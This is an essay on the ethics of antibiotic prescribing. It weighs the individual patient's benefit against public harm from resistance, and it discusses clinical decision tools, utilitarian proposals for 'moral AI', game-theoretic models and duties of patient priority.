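# Antibiotic prescribing between the patient and the public: can doctors and AI decision tools serve both?

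## Antibiotics, resistance and what a doctor owes

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them growing. Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to withstand a drug that used to work against them. Bacteria acquire resistance through mutation or by taking up genes from other bacteria, and each course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria an advantage. A prescription can therefore cure the patient and also slightly increase the number of resistant bacteria, some of which will later infect people whom the usual drugs can no longer help.

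Since penicillin was introduced, doctors have faced the question of how much that later harm should count when they choose a drug. The people who build decision tools, software that estimates a patient's risks or recommends a treatment, now face it too, whether their tools run on fixed rules, statistics or machine learning. Some ethicists want such tools to weigh the interests of everyone a prescription affects. Others hold that a doctor has a duty to put the present patient ahead of strangers. A third group thinks the patient's and the public's interests conflict so seldom that the dilemma is mostly a distraction. A fourth wants public bodies to settle the trade-off in advance so that nobody has to do so at the bedside.

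Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were "associated with" resistance, including 1.14 million "attributable to" it. The first figure estimates how many deaths would have been avoided if the people with resistant infections had had no infection at all. The 1.14 million are the deaths that would have been avoided if they had had the same infections but the drugs still worked, so this figure is the better measure of the effect of resistance itself. World Health Organization (WHO) officials were still using these estimates in November 2026, although The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) wrongly presents the two as separate groups of deaths. Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050. The US government's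 latest national figures, reported in IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026), are more than 9.3 million drug-resistant infections a year, including fungal ones, and more than 39,000 deaths.

### Treating before the results are back

A doctor who suspects a serious bacterial infection usually cannot wait to learn which bacterium is responsible. To find out, a laboratory has to grow the bacteria from a sample of urine or blood, identify them and test them against different drugs. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) reports that cancer patients in US hospitals with urinary infections received their first antibiotic after a median of two to three hours. When the culture grew a multidrug-resistant organism (a bacterium that resists several classes of antibiotic),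 that result took four to five days on average. Until the result arrives, doctors treat empirically, which means they choose a drug based on probability. In places without good laboratories, the result may never arrive. The Straits Times reported that only 36% of countries have a national reference laboratory that can test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi that the WHO monitors.

The first drug gives coverage if it works against the bacterium causing the infection. Coverage matters a good deal when the patient is very ill. Ohnuma, Chihara and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Appropriate Empirical Antimicrobial Therapy With In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 32,100 patients with bloodstream infections at 183 US hospitals. Among those infected with gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes the most common cause of urinary infections, *Escherichia coli*, 12.8% died in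 hospital when the first drug gave coverage and 20.7% when it did not. Patients without coverage also differed in other ways; about 9% of them had come from another hospital, compared with 0.5% of the rest. After adjusting for transfers, age, other illnesses and severity, the study found that coverage was still associated with roughly half the odds of death. *The Impact of Early Empirical Antibiotic Therapy*, a smaller study of 1,132 patients with *Klebsiella* in the blood, found a wider gap, with 41% dying within 30 days when the first drug did not give coverage and 22% when it did. Both studies were observational, so some of the difference may come from factors that hospitals do not record.

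Numbers like these lead doctors to prescribe broader drugs. Standard-spectrum antibiotics act on the usual causes of an infection. Extended-spectrum antibiotics also act on many resistant bacteria, so hospitals try to hold them back. Since the broader drug covers more possibilities, a doctor who worries only about undertreatment can nearly always find a reason to use it. Doctors also have less creditable reasons, and Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, point to fear of blame for treating too little and the habits of senior colleagues. They also note that uncertainty about the diagnosis leads doctors to prescribe more broadly, even though it makes the broader drug less likely to help.

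The broader drug can also harm the patient. Ohnuma and colleagues list allergic reactions, kidney injury and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that multiplies when antibiotics have killed the bacteria that compete with it.

### A patient on the ward

An adult on a general ward has a urinary infection, is not critically ill, and has a 6% risk of a multidrug-resistant organism. Urinary infection is the second most common infection that brings people into hospital, according to *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024), and doctors overuse extended-spectrum drugs for it although most patients are at low risk. Of 100 such patients, about 94 have no multidrug-resistant organism and would probably do as well on a standard-spectrum drug. The other six might not, and the doctor has to choose a drug before anyone can tell which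 six they are.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the patient's benefit from the broader drug. Suppose a mismatched first drug were as dangerous here as in the gram-negative bloodstream infections, where it was associated with about 8 extra deaths per 100 patients. Suppose also that the standard drug always failed against the resistant organisms and the broader one always worked. Giving everyone the broader drug would then prevent about one death in every 210 such patients (6% of 7.9%). The true benefit is very likely much smaller, because about 70% of those bloodstream patients needed intensive care and the ward patient does not. It is still not zero, and a longer illness matters too.

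In the INSPIRE trials, which Gohil and colleagues ran in US hospitals, the decision tool was part of the system that doctors use to order drugs. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic in the emergency department or on a general ward within 72 hours of admission, the tool estimated the patient's risk of infection with the bacteria that justify that drug. For an abdominal infection, for example, an order for vancomycin prompted an estimate for methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), and an order for cefepime prompted one for *Pseudomonas*.

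The estimates came from classification and regression trees, a statistical method that splits past patients into smaller and smaller groups by factors such as antibiotic use in the past year. A new patient's estimated risk is based on how common the resistant bacterium was in that patient's group. The researchers used records of 927,008 patients and more than 60 variables, including earlier test results, other illnesses and how often each hospital saw resistant bacteria. If the estimated risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard-spectrum drug. The doctor could override it for any reason.

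The ward patient's 6% risk is below the 10% threshold, so the prompt appears. It would not appear if the threshold were 3%. The software compares one risk to the patient with a fixed threshold and does not estimate harm to other people. But choosing 10% is in effect a judgement about how much risk to accept on behalf of every patient below the threshold in order to avoid broader drugs.

### How a course breeds resistance

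Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave an early account of the harm in 1945. In a passage that Jamrozik and Heriot quote, he describes how doses that are too small leave behind bacteria "educated to resist penicillin", which pass from person to person until they infect someone the drug cannot save. Fleming held the "thoughtless person playing with penicillin treatment" morally responsible for that death. His account has shaped advice to patients ever since, including on how long a course should last. Jamrozik and Heriot think this account is accurate only in a narrow set of situations. Most of the resistance caused by medical use arises in bacteria that were not the target of treatment.

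*Bystander Selection for Antimicrobial Resistance* (Morley, Woods and Read, 2019) explains how antibiotics can promote resistance in bacteria they were not prescribed to treat. Trillions of bacteria, most of them harmless, live on the skin and in the mouth and gut. A drug for a chest infection reaches many of them, killing the susceptible ones and leaving space for any resistant variants to multiply. It also weakens the protection that established gut bacteria provide against newcomers, so resistant strains from outside can move in. At low concentrations, some antibiotics even make bacteria exchange genes more readily, which can pass resistance from a harmless species to a dangerous one. Such transfers between species are fairly rare, but a single one can cause harm if the new strain spreads.

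Several of the bystanders are dangerous when they spread to other parts of the body. *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, for example, can live harmlessly in the gut but cause serious disease in the blood or urinary tract. By one US estimate that Morley and colleagues cite, over 90% of its exposure to antibiotics happens while doctors are treating something else. The share is over 80% for *E. coli*, *Staphylococcus aureus* and three other species. Fleming's picture is closer to the truth for gonorrhoea, because about 85% of that bacterium's exposure to cephalosporins, a major class of antibiotics, comes from attempts to treat it.

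The extra resistance usually peaks near the end of a course and fades over weeks or months. Patients who had just finished a penicillin-type drug were four times as likely as untreated people to carry resistant *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, in their airways. Patients who took a macrolide, another common class of antibiotic, were still at least twice as likely as untreated people to carry it three months after treatment.

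The patient who takes an antibiotic is often the first to be harmed by the resistance it promotes. Bacteria that cause urinary infections tend to come from the patient's own gut. In one study of 903 adults with *E. coli* urinary infections, those with ampicillin-resistant bacteria had 3.9 times the odds of having taken a week or more of amoxicillin, a closely related drug, in the previous month. Most of those who had taken it did so for a respiratory infection. Morley and colleagues warn that studies of this design can overstate the link between a drug and resistant infections, because the earlier drug may have prevented some infections with susceptible bacteria.

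Other people pick up resistant bacteria through contact with infected patients, healthy carriers, animals or contaminated surroundings. Carriers usually feel well and can carry the bacteria for years, according to Jamrozik and Heriot, and a stay in hospital can expose someone to resistant strains that are rare at home. Sanitation and infection control reduce the spread. The ward patient's prescription harms a stranger only if resistant bacteria multiply in the patient, reach the stranger and cause an infection that the stranger's doctors fail to treat in time. There is plenty of evidence for the first step but much less for the whole chain. Morley and colleagues could find no data linking increased resistance among one patient's bystander bacteria to later resistant infections in other patients. This lack of data does not mean the harm is zero, but anyone weighing the harm of a single course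 has to estimate it indirectly.

### What the codes ask of doctors

Professional codes tell doctors to care about both the patient and the public. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers and regulates doctors in the UK, and its current standards, *Good medical practice* (2023), took effect in January 2024. They require doctors to make the care of patients their "first concern" and to "protect and promote the health of patients and the public". Doctors may prescribe a drug only when they are satisfied that it will meet the patient's needs, and when they use resources they must consider their responsibilities "to patients and the wider population".

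The earlier edition, the GMC's *Good medical practice* (2013), used the singular in "Make the care of your patient your first concern." It contained the same duty to protect public health, but its paragraph on resources did not mention the wider population. It also defined "you must" as an "overriding duty or principle", whereas the current edition defines it as a duty that doctors must meet or be able to justify not meeting. All three changes give doctors slightly more room to consider people other than the patient they are treating. Reading them as permission to give a patient a worse drug for the public's sake would be a stretch, because the current edition still requires treatment to meet the patient's own needs.

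The American Medical Association's *Principles of Medical Ethics* are structured similarly. They require doctors to treat responsibility to a patient as paramount while caring for that patient, and also to recognise a responsibility to take part in work that improves public health.

The words "first" and "paramount" put the patient ahead, but neither body says how to weigh the patient's benefit against harm to others, such as whether a very small gain to the patient should outweigh a larger expected harm. The GMC says that its standards are not "a set of rules" and that doctors must use judgement to apply them. For the ward patient, a doctor could defend the standard drug as effective treatment that also protects the public, or the extended one as the safer choice for the person whose care comes first. Jamrozik and Heriot observe that, in practice, doctors who see a conflict often favour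 the patient in front of them over distant or future ones.

Moral theories may offer guidance where the codes don't. In utilitarian ethics, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone's good equally. A 2022 proposal would base antibiotic decision tools on this view. In duty-based ethics, people have duties to one another, such as a doctor's duty to care for the patients they have taken on, and may not set those duties aside just because doing so would produce more good. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do in the doctor's position.

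A utilitarian needs an estimate of the harm to others before recommending either drug for the ward patient. Someone who starts from duty has to decide whether the standard drug still counts as the care this patient is owed, given a 6% chance that the infection involves a multidrug-resistant organism. A virtue ethicist would also consider motive, because a doctor may choose the broader drug out of concern for the patient or fear of blame.

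## The utilitarian case: a tool should weigh everyone affected

In 2022, Bolton, Badea and three colleagues at Imperial College London proposed building antibiotic decision tools on utilitarian ethics. In *Developing moral AI to support decision-making about antimicrobial use*, they argue that such a tool must strike a moral balance between the needs of one patient and those of "the wider and future society". It should give prescribers enough confidence in its advice to fulfil the duties of a doctor, and the advice should also take account of the benefit to society.

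Doctors already make this trade-off, but with little information. Bolton and colleagues think software could estimate how likely a drug is to help the patient and how much it will add to resistance. The estimates would probably come from separate models, and the authors suggest that a further model, a mathematical function or an experienced clinician could combine them. Each option requires an ethical judgment about how much weight to give each estimate, which the designers cannot avoid by improving the predictions.

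Bolton, Badea and colleagues became more committed to utilitarianism as they revised their work. Their preprint, *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making* (2022), compares utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics and leaves the choice to developers, regulators and users. The published version calls a utilitarian approach "most suitable" because of the number of people resistance may affect, and because they think current best practice, a utilitarian calculation and the principles of medical ethics agree. They think duty-based ethics may fit better for knee replacements, or insulin for type 1 diabetes, where nearly all the effects fall on the patient. They compare antibiotics with organ donation, where treating one person can mean not treating another.

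The number of people affected is a good reason for a tool to count harm to others, but it does not settle how much that harm should count. Someone who thinks doctors owe their own patients a special duty can agree that resistance harms millions and still deny that a stranger's interests weigh as much as the patient's. The comparison with organ donation does not settle the question either, because the people who allocate organs choose among patients who all have a claim on them, whereas the ward doctor has taken on the patient but not the strangers.

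Bolton and colleagues also say the GMC's duties of a doctor fit utilitarianism, since doctors must consider wider society. A page later, they call the same duties "relatively deontology-focused" (based on duty), since the patient is the primary concern. The second description is closer to the GMC's text, because a utilitarian who counts everyone equally has no basic reason to put the patient first.

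### Bentham's calculus, row by row

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, proposed a method for adding up pleasures and pains in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bolton and colleagues apply the method's seven factors to the decision to start antibiotic treatment.

| Heading | Bentham's question | Bolton and colleagues' answer | Their score |
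|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong is the pleasure? | Treatment could save the patient's life | Highly positive |
| Duration | How long will it last? | Extra life is beyond measure; resistance will probably continue in the near future | Positive |
| Certainty | How likely is it? | Treatment may or may not help, and always carries a risk of resistance | Neutral without more information |
| Propinquity | How soon will it come? | Treatment can work at once, but resistance can also evolve at once | Neutral without more information |
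| Fecundity | Will more of the same follow? | None given | Unable to assign |
| Purity | Will it stay free of the opposite? | None given | Unable to assign |
| Extent | How many people does it affect? | Treatment affects the patient and those close to them; resistance may affect everyone | Immensely negative |

The authors hope AI can help fill in the neutral rows by estimating how likely the drug is to work and how likely it is to promote resistance. The blank rows, purity and fecundity, matter more. Bentham called a pleasure pure if it was unlikely to lead to pain, so a cure that leads to resistant infections later is clearly impure. Fecundity would cover the further good that follows a cure, such as the patient's later years of health. With both rows blank, nearly all the harm of resistance is counted under extent.

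Bentham's instructions are to work out the balance of good and bad for one person, repeat the process for each other person affected, and add up the results, so extent is not a separate score. If a prescription had a one-in-a-million chance of harming a stranger, the sum would count that harm in proportion to its probability. Bolton and colleagues describe resistance as a risk under certainty, but under extent they drop the probability and call its development "a certainty" that may cause suffering and death for everyone. A course of antibiotics may be nearly certain to favour some resistant bacteria, but it is not nearly certain to hurt any particular person.

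### Charging one prescription with all the harm

Bolton and colleagues conclude from this table that a prescription is justified only if the intensity and duration of the patient's gain outweigh the harm to everyone else. They think only a "utility monster" could gain that much, and that one is unlikely to exist. The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. It gets so much more happiness from resources than others lose by giving them up that the theory would require sacrificing everyone else to it.

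The conclusion rests on a mistaken comparison of one patient's benefit with the harm done by all prescriptions together. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly all antibiotic treatment. A patient with a bloodstream infection has a great deal to gain from the right drug, but the million or so people whom resistance kills each year lose more in total.

Suppose the doctors in a region write 10,000 prescriptions, each with a 1% chance of saving the patient's life. The prescriptions save 100 lives, but the resulting resistance kills five people. A tool that counted all five deaths against each prescription would advise against every one, since a 1% chance of saving a life is worth less than five lives. If doctors followed that advice, 95 more people would die than if they ignored it. On average, each prescription causes 1/2,000 of a death, which is a twentieth of its expected benefit. A utilitarian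 can therefore approve of treatment without assuming that the patient gains far more from being alive than other people do.

Bolton and colleagues call for less "inappropriate" antibiotic use, so they surely don't want doctors to stop treating infections. They rightly want AI to weigh the effect of "a particular agent" on resistance against the likelihood that it will work, but their table doesn't include this comparison.

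### People alive now and people not yet born

Bolton and colleagues are also inconsistent about whose happiness counts. They use "total-average utility", which they describe as the average happiness of people currently alive. But when they discuss justice, one of the four standard principles of medical ethics, they say that doctors owe fair care to everyone, whether or not they are "alive yet", and that most of the people who will ever need care have probably not been born.

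A tool can count only people now alive, or it can also count people not yet born, but it cannot do both. If it counts only the living, it ignores the loss of a drug to a child born next year. If it also counts everyone to come, their loss could outweigh everything else in the sum. How much this choice matters in practice depends on how long the extra resistance lasts. If the resistance fades within months, nearly all the people it harms are alive today, but if it makes a drug useless for generations, most of them are not yet born.

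A consistent utilitarian would probably count harm to future people, since pain is equally bad whenever it occurs. That harm need not be limitless. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *Antimicrobial Footprints, Fairness, and Collective Harm*, notes that resistance eventually emerges to any antimicrobial drug, and that overuse makes it emerge faster than necessary. On this view, overuse harms future people by making a drug fail them earlier than it had to. Littmann and Viens (2015), in *The Ethical Significance of Antimicrobial Resistance*, similarly suggest that people today may owe future generations good management of resistance rather than a permanent solution.

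Littmann and Viens also raise a problem of fairness. Resistance does disproportionate harm in low-income countries, where many people still cannot get the antibiotics they need. A utilitarian cares about the size of those harms, but not directly about whether the people who suffer them had a fair share of the benefits of antibiotics.

### A marginal rule

The utilitarian argument becomes workable if the tool compares only what one choice adds to another. Economists call this a marginal comparison. The tool should recommend drug A over drug B when

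*b* > *w* × *h*

where *b* is the patient's extra expected benefit from A, *h* is the extra expected harm that A does to others through resistance, and *w* is the weight on others. Drug B can also be no drug at all. Benefit and harm have to be in the same units, such as expected deaths or years of healthy life. The patient's side of the sum includes side effects and the risk that the patient's own next infection will be resistant.

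A utilitarian sets *w* at 1, so a stranger's death counts as much as the patient's, while a doctor who considers only the patient sets it at 0. Many people would choose a value in between. At 0.2, for example, one death among a doctor's own patients counts as much as five among strangers.

The previous section put the ward patient's benefit from the broader drug at no more than about one death avoided per 210 such patients. To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose the true benefit is one death avoided per 1,000 patients, and that the broader drug causes one extra death among other people for every 500 courses. The two sides of the rule are then equal when *w* is 0.5, so the rule favors the standard drug if strangers get more than half the patient's weight and the broader drug if they get less.

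The rule also helps to interpret a threshold like the 10% in the INSPIRE trials. Let *p* be the patient's risk of a resistant organism, *c* the benefit of coverage if the patient has one, and *s* the harm the broader drug does to the patient through side effects. The extra benefit *b* is then *p* × *c* − *s*, so the broader drug is worth giving when

*p* > (*s* + *w* × *h*) / *c*

Nobody can tell from a 10% threshold alone how much the public counts. The weight on others could be large, or it could equally be zero if the side effects are a tenth as bad for the patient as coverage is good. So a doctor can follow the prompt without any thought for the public.

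The harm *h* varies even for the same drug. Bolton and colleagues note that resistance varies by region and changes as bacteria evolve, and that uniform treatment itself drives resistance. A tool that recommended the same drug for every patient with a urinary infection would change the harm it was meant to estimate.

### Why sensible prescriptions can add up to a bad result

The rule is applied to one prescription at a time, but the effect of each prescription depends on all the others. *Do We Need to Put Society First?* (Foster and Grundmann, 2006) describes this problem using the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which herders share a pasture. A herder who adds a cow gets all the benefit, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the harm from overgrazing. Each herder therefore has a reason to keep adding cows, and eventually the pasture is ruined.

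*Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance* (Colman, Krockow and colleagues, 2019) models the comparison as a formal game. The players are doctors whose patients may have a bacterial infection, and each decides how often to prescribe an antibiotic. They care only about illness among their own patients, so *w* is 0. The drug's effectiveness falls in proportion to *q*, the share of patients who receive it, from perfect at *q* = 0 to none at *q* = 1.

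Let *φ* be the chance that a patient has a bacterial infection, and set the risk of serious illness from an untreated infection at 1. An untreated patient then has a risk of *φ*, and treatment multiplies that risk by *q*. Unless everyone is already on the drug, *q* is less than 1, so treatment lowers the patient's risk. Game theorists call treating a dominant strategy, one that is better for the player whatever the other players do. But when every doctor follows it, *q* reaches 1 and treated patients are no better off than untreated ones.

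Patients would do better if every doctor gave the drug to half of their patients. The untreated half would have a risk of *φ* and the treated half a risk of 0.5*φ*, for an average of 0.75*φ*. But any one doctor could treat all of their own patients and cut those patients' average risk to about 0.5*φ*, with almost no effect on *q*. Colman and colleagues also modelled doctors gradually switching to whatever works better for their patients. From any starting point above zero, prescribing rises until everyone receives the drug, and it rises fastest when a third of patients are receiving it.

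Unlike the herders, these doctors are not being greedy, because the benefit goes to their patients. Krockow, Tarrant and Colman (2021) question the usual view that such prescribing is selfish. Doctors can produce the bad result by doing what they were trained to do.

Colman and colleagues did not have their doctors weigh the risk to other patients, but such a weight, *w*, is easy to add. When a share *q* of patients is treated, treating one more lowers that patient's risk by *φ*(1 − *q*) and raises the combined risk of the other treated patients by *φq*. If all doctors use weight *w*, they therefore stop expanding treatment when *q* reaches 1/(1 + *w*). With a weight of 1, they treat half of patients, which is the best result for patients as a group. With a weight of 0.5, they treat two thirds, and patients still get 89% of the possible improvement over universal prescribing. So in this model,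 doctors can favour their own patients quite heavily and still avoid most of the damage.

But this works only if doctors all hold back. A doctor who does so alone leaves some patients at higher risk and barely changes *q*. This is one of the better arguments for building the weight into software, since a tool that many hospitals use can apply the same weight to all their prescriptions at once.

The numbers depend on strong assumptions. The best share is one half only because the drug loses all its effect when everyone takes it. Colman and colleagues show that if the drug still cut the risk by more than half under universal use, treating everyone would be best for patients as a group and there would be no tragedy. They also assume that side effects are minor and that doctors choose only whether to treat, whereas the ward doctor is going to treat and has to choose between two drugs.

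Porco, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?*, had already found that the interests of patient and public do not always conflict. They modelled infections that spread from person to person, so that curing one patient also protects others. In their simpler model, wider treatment made resistant infections more common but reduced other infections by at least as much, so society was no worse off. They then added a mild stage of illness that could become severe, and asked whether patients should be treated during the mild stage. Depending on the values they assumed, early treatment could help both the patient and society, harm both, or help one and harm the other. A tragedy of the commons was possible when resistance seldom arose during treatment but resistant strains spread easily.

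Treating the ward patient probably prevents few infections in other people, because the patient's own gut bacteria caused the infection. For an infection that spreads easily, a utilitarian tool would have to weigh the infections that treatment prevents against the harm it does through resistance.

*A game theoretic approach* (2021), a later study, suggests that a tool could reduce overuse by giving doctors less detailed information. Suppose a doctor would treat anyone with more than a 20% chance of a bacterial infection, while the best threshold for society is 40%. If the software reports exact percentages, the doctor treats the patients between 20% and 40%. If it reports only "low" for everyone below 40%, and the average chance in that group is 15%, the doctor has no reason to treat any of them. The study's model has only two doctors and a yes-or-no choice. The approach also makes the utilitarian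 position less comfortable, because the tool works by withholding information that would have changed how doctors treated their patients.

### Can a harm be too small to matter?

A doctor might reply that one prescription makes no noticeable difference to resistance, so there is nothing to weigh. Schwenkenbecher calls this the "impotence objection" and takes it seriously. If an act can be wrong only because of its own effects, it is hard to say why anyone should avoid an act with no discernible effect.

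A utilitarian can answer that, in the game, no single patient would notice the effect of one more prescription, but when half of all patients are on the drug, the tiny increases in everyone else's risk add up to exactly as much as the treated patient gains. This answer requires each prescription to have some real effect, however small or unlikely.

Schwenkenbecher looks for an answer that doesn't depend on the effect of a single act. She first considers whether people who overuse antibiotics unfairly free-ride on others' restraint, but rejects this argument because it requires a collectively agreed scheme, which the WHO's recommendations are not. She finds the idea of collective harm more promising. On this view, people can act wrongly by joining in a practice that they know does damage when enough others join in. She doubts that most of the public knows enough about resistance to meet that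 condition. By contrast, 96% of 1,530 infectious disease professionals in a US survey that Colman and colleagues cite believed that overprescribing could lead to a tragedy of the commons.

### Duties that are not weights

Even with a good estimate of the harm, the marginal rule can represent a doctor's duty to the patient only as a weight below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for classic utilitarians, breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on people, not because of the promise itself. Many people think a doctor who takes on a patient has made something like a promise, and that it rules out some choices regardless of their total benefits and harms. Philosophers call such a duty a constraint.

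A single weight *w* on strangers' interests, relative to the patient's, cannot represent a limit on the risk a doctor will impose on a patient. A doctor might accept an extra risk to the patient of one in 10,000 to spare strangers a risk of one in 1,000, but refuse to expose a patient to a one-in-ten risk of death even to save two strangers. The first choice requires a *w* above 0.1 and the second a *w* below 0.05. The choices are still consistent, because there is a level of risk this doctor will not impose on a patient, and strangers' interests count only below that level.

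A tool could do the same by first excluding any drug that exposes the patient to more than a set level of risk, then applying the marginal rule to the rest. Someone would still have to set that level. In *Ethics and Drug Resistance* (2020), a collection they edited, Jamrozik and Selgelid describe one approach, by Littmann and two co-authors, that borrows from the limits research ethics places on risks to volunteers.

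Duties can also protect strangers. In the same collection, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu argue that people have a moral obligation to use fewer antibiotics when they can do so with little or no sacrifice, which they call an "easy rescue". They think such cases are most likely in rich countries, where the health system can step in if going without proves more dangerous than expected. The ward patient is already in hospital and would still get an antibiotic, and staff could switch to the broader drug if the standard one failed. Whether the standard drug counts as an easy rescue depends on how much the delay would harm the six patients in 100 who need the broader one.

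## The case for putting the present patient first

Many doctors would object to the marginal rule whatever its numbers. A patient who comes into hospital with an infection is ill, often frightened, and unable to compare antibiotics, so the patient leaves the choice to the doctor and trusts that the doctor will make it for the patient's own good. On this view, a doctor who accepts a slightly higher risk to the patient for the sake of strangers, without telling the patient, breaks that trust even if the strangers gain more than the patient loses.

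Doctors can hold this view without thinking that their own patients matter more than anyone else, because they see the duty as part of the role, much like a defence lawyer's duty to a client. A lawyer who argued half-heartedly because the public would be safer with the client in prison would have failed the client, even if crime fell as a result.

Defenders of the patient's priority think a doctor who secretly breaches a patient's trust wrongs that patient even if the patient never finds out. A utilitarian can count damage to trust as a harm, but an undiscovered breach does no such damage. Most patients like the one on the ward would do well on the standard drug and never have a reason to ask why the doctor chose it, so a utilitarian would have to count the secrecy as harmless in their case.

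The doctor also knows far more about the patient than about people who might pick up a resistant strain next year. Staff can examine the patient and usually see within a few days whether the drug is working. They can't do that for the others, so a doctor who gives those people weight is weighing a risk they can estimate fairly well against one that is largely a guess.

### Serving two masters

American doctors had much the same argument about money. In *The Doctor's Master* (1984), Norman Levinsky argued that doctors must do whatever they believe may help the patient they are treating, regardless of cost. Marcia Angell's *The Doctor as Double Agent* (1993) objected to asking doctors to save money for insurers when they were supposed to be acting for their patients. Limiting antibiotics to protect other patients is a more respectable motive than saving an insurer money, but it still means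 the doctor is working partly for someone other than the patient being treated.

*Rationing of Antibiotics in the Critically Ill* (Oczkowski, 2017) describes the conflict from an intensive care doctor's perspective. Stewardship programmes in intensive care usually combine advance approval of the strongest antibiotics by an infectious disease specialist with joint decisions about when to cut treatment back. To Oczkowski, holding back antibiotics when patients are at their sickest feels like "a betrayal of the patient in front of us". That patient would also benefit from less antibiotic resistance, but only if they live long enough.

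Oczkowski argues that these programmes ration care at the bedside, using the physician Peter Ubel's definition. A doctor rations at the bedside by withholding something they could provide and believe would be best for the patient, mainly for someone else's benefit. Ward doctors can provide the broader drug because they can override the INSPIRE prompt. Whether the rest of the definition applies depends on why they order the standard drug instead. A doctor who does so to slow resistance, despite believing the broader drug is slightly better for the patient, is rationing. It isn't rationing if the doctor believes the broader drug's side effects cancel out its small advantage, although the patient's record would show the same order.

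Oczkowski accepts that rationing can be fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that it is fair if the decisions and the reasons for them are public, fair-minded people can accept those reasons as relevant, there is a way to appeal, and somebody enforces these conditions. Oczkowski thinks stewardship programmes offer a fair process of this kind. In *Antimicrobial resistance and antimicrobial stewardship programmes*, a commentary on Oczkowski's argument, Giubilini goes further and treats rationing as the simple answer to a tragedy of the commons.

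This defence does not fully answer the complaint about trust. Patients in intensive care are usually too ill to follow such decisions, so in practice the staff know the reasons but the person who bears the risk does not. Oczkowski also conceded that there was then little evidence that stewardship programmes reduced resistant organisms, probably in part because early studies had set out to show that restraint did not cause many more deaths. Those studies found no huge increase. Still, it is hard to justify asking a patient to accept some extra risk when nobody has shown that anyone else benefits.

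An expensive treatment leaves less money for other people, but a course of antibiotics can injure them. This difference weakens the case for putting the present patient first, because loyalty to a patient is a good excuse for failing to save strangers money but a weaker one for harming them.

Travis Rieder and Chelsea Modlin develop this point in *Antimicrobial Stewardship*, a 2024 special issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics. They think the idea of stewardship is too weak to create a duty. Most people agree that cutting their carbon emissions is good, for example, but do not think every unnecessary car journey is wrong. Rieder and Modlin instead base the doctor's duty on the older rule against doing harm. A doctor must not expose a patient to an antibiotic's risks for too little benefit, or unnecessarily expose the patient's family, roommates and other close contacts to resistant bacteria,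 which do spread to these people after a patient leaves hospital. This argument clearly rules out antibiotics for a viral infection. It does not settle the ward patient's case, because the broader drug may benefit that patient somewhat, and somebody has to decide whether the benefit is enough.

### How far the priority goes

"The patient comes first" could mean that the patient's interests always take priority, that they take priority only when the risk to the patient exceeds some level, or that they take priority unless the patient agrees otherwise.

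If the patient's interests always win, the weight on others is 0. The broader drug can harm the patient too, so the doctor will not always choose it, but must do so if it is better for the patient by any margin. Suppose again that it saves one ward patient in 1,000 and causes one death among other people for every 500 courses. The doctor would have to prescribe it. The doctor would still have to prescribe it if it caused one death for every 50 courses, which is twenty deaths among other people for each patient saved, and few people would accept that.

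Absolute priority for the present patient also gives no guidance when the person whom resistance might harm is another of the doctor's patients, which is common on a ward. Resistant bacteria can pass from one patient to the person in the next bed, who has put the same trust in the doctor.

It is easier to defend a threshold, under which strangers' interests count only when the extra risk to the patient is small. An ambulance driver may speed through a town, at some risk to pedestrians, for a patient in cardiac arrest but not for one with a sprained ankle.

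Suppose the doctor will accept an extra risk of death of up to 1 in 500. The ward patient has a 6% risk of a resistant organism, so the standard drug stays within that limit if a mismatched first drug causes fewer than about 3.3 extra deaths per 100 patients with such an organism (0.2% divided by 6%). In the gram-negative bloodstream infections that Ohnuma and colleagues studied, the difference was about 8 per 100. So the doctor has to judge whether a mismatch is less than about 40% as dangerous for the ward patient as it was for those much sicker people, which seems likely. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would have to be less than about a fifth as dangerous, and the answer is less clear. For a patient with a bloodstream infection and a 30% risk of a resistant organism, the standard drug adds a risk of more than 2 in 100. That exceeds both limits, so the doctor would choose the broader drug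 regardless of its effect on other people.

A limit on the extra risk from each decision does not protect a patient who faces many such decisions. Over ten infections, an extra risk of just under 1 in 500 each time adds up to nearly 1 in 50. Someone with recurrent urinary infections could bear far more of the burden of restraint than other patients, so the limit should probably cover a patient's treatment over a year or longer.

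Asking the patient seems the most direct way to honor their trust. The ward patient is not critically ill and could probably answer. The doctor could explain that the standard drug will very likely work, that the broader one may be slightly safer, and that holding it back helps to protect other people. A patient who agreed to the standard drug would have little reason to feel betrayed. But it is hard to refuse a doctor whose help you need, and patients who are delirious or on a ventilator cannot answer. Asking also means that only generous patients would take the small risk, while everyone else went on receiving the broader drug. Some ethicists appeal instead to an agreement that people could make before they fall ill.

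### How doctors weigh resistance in practice

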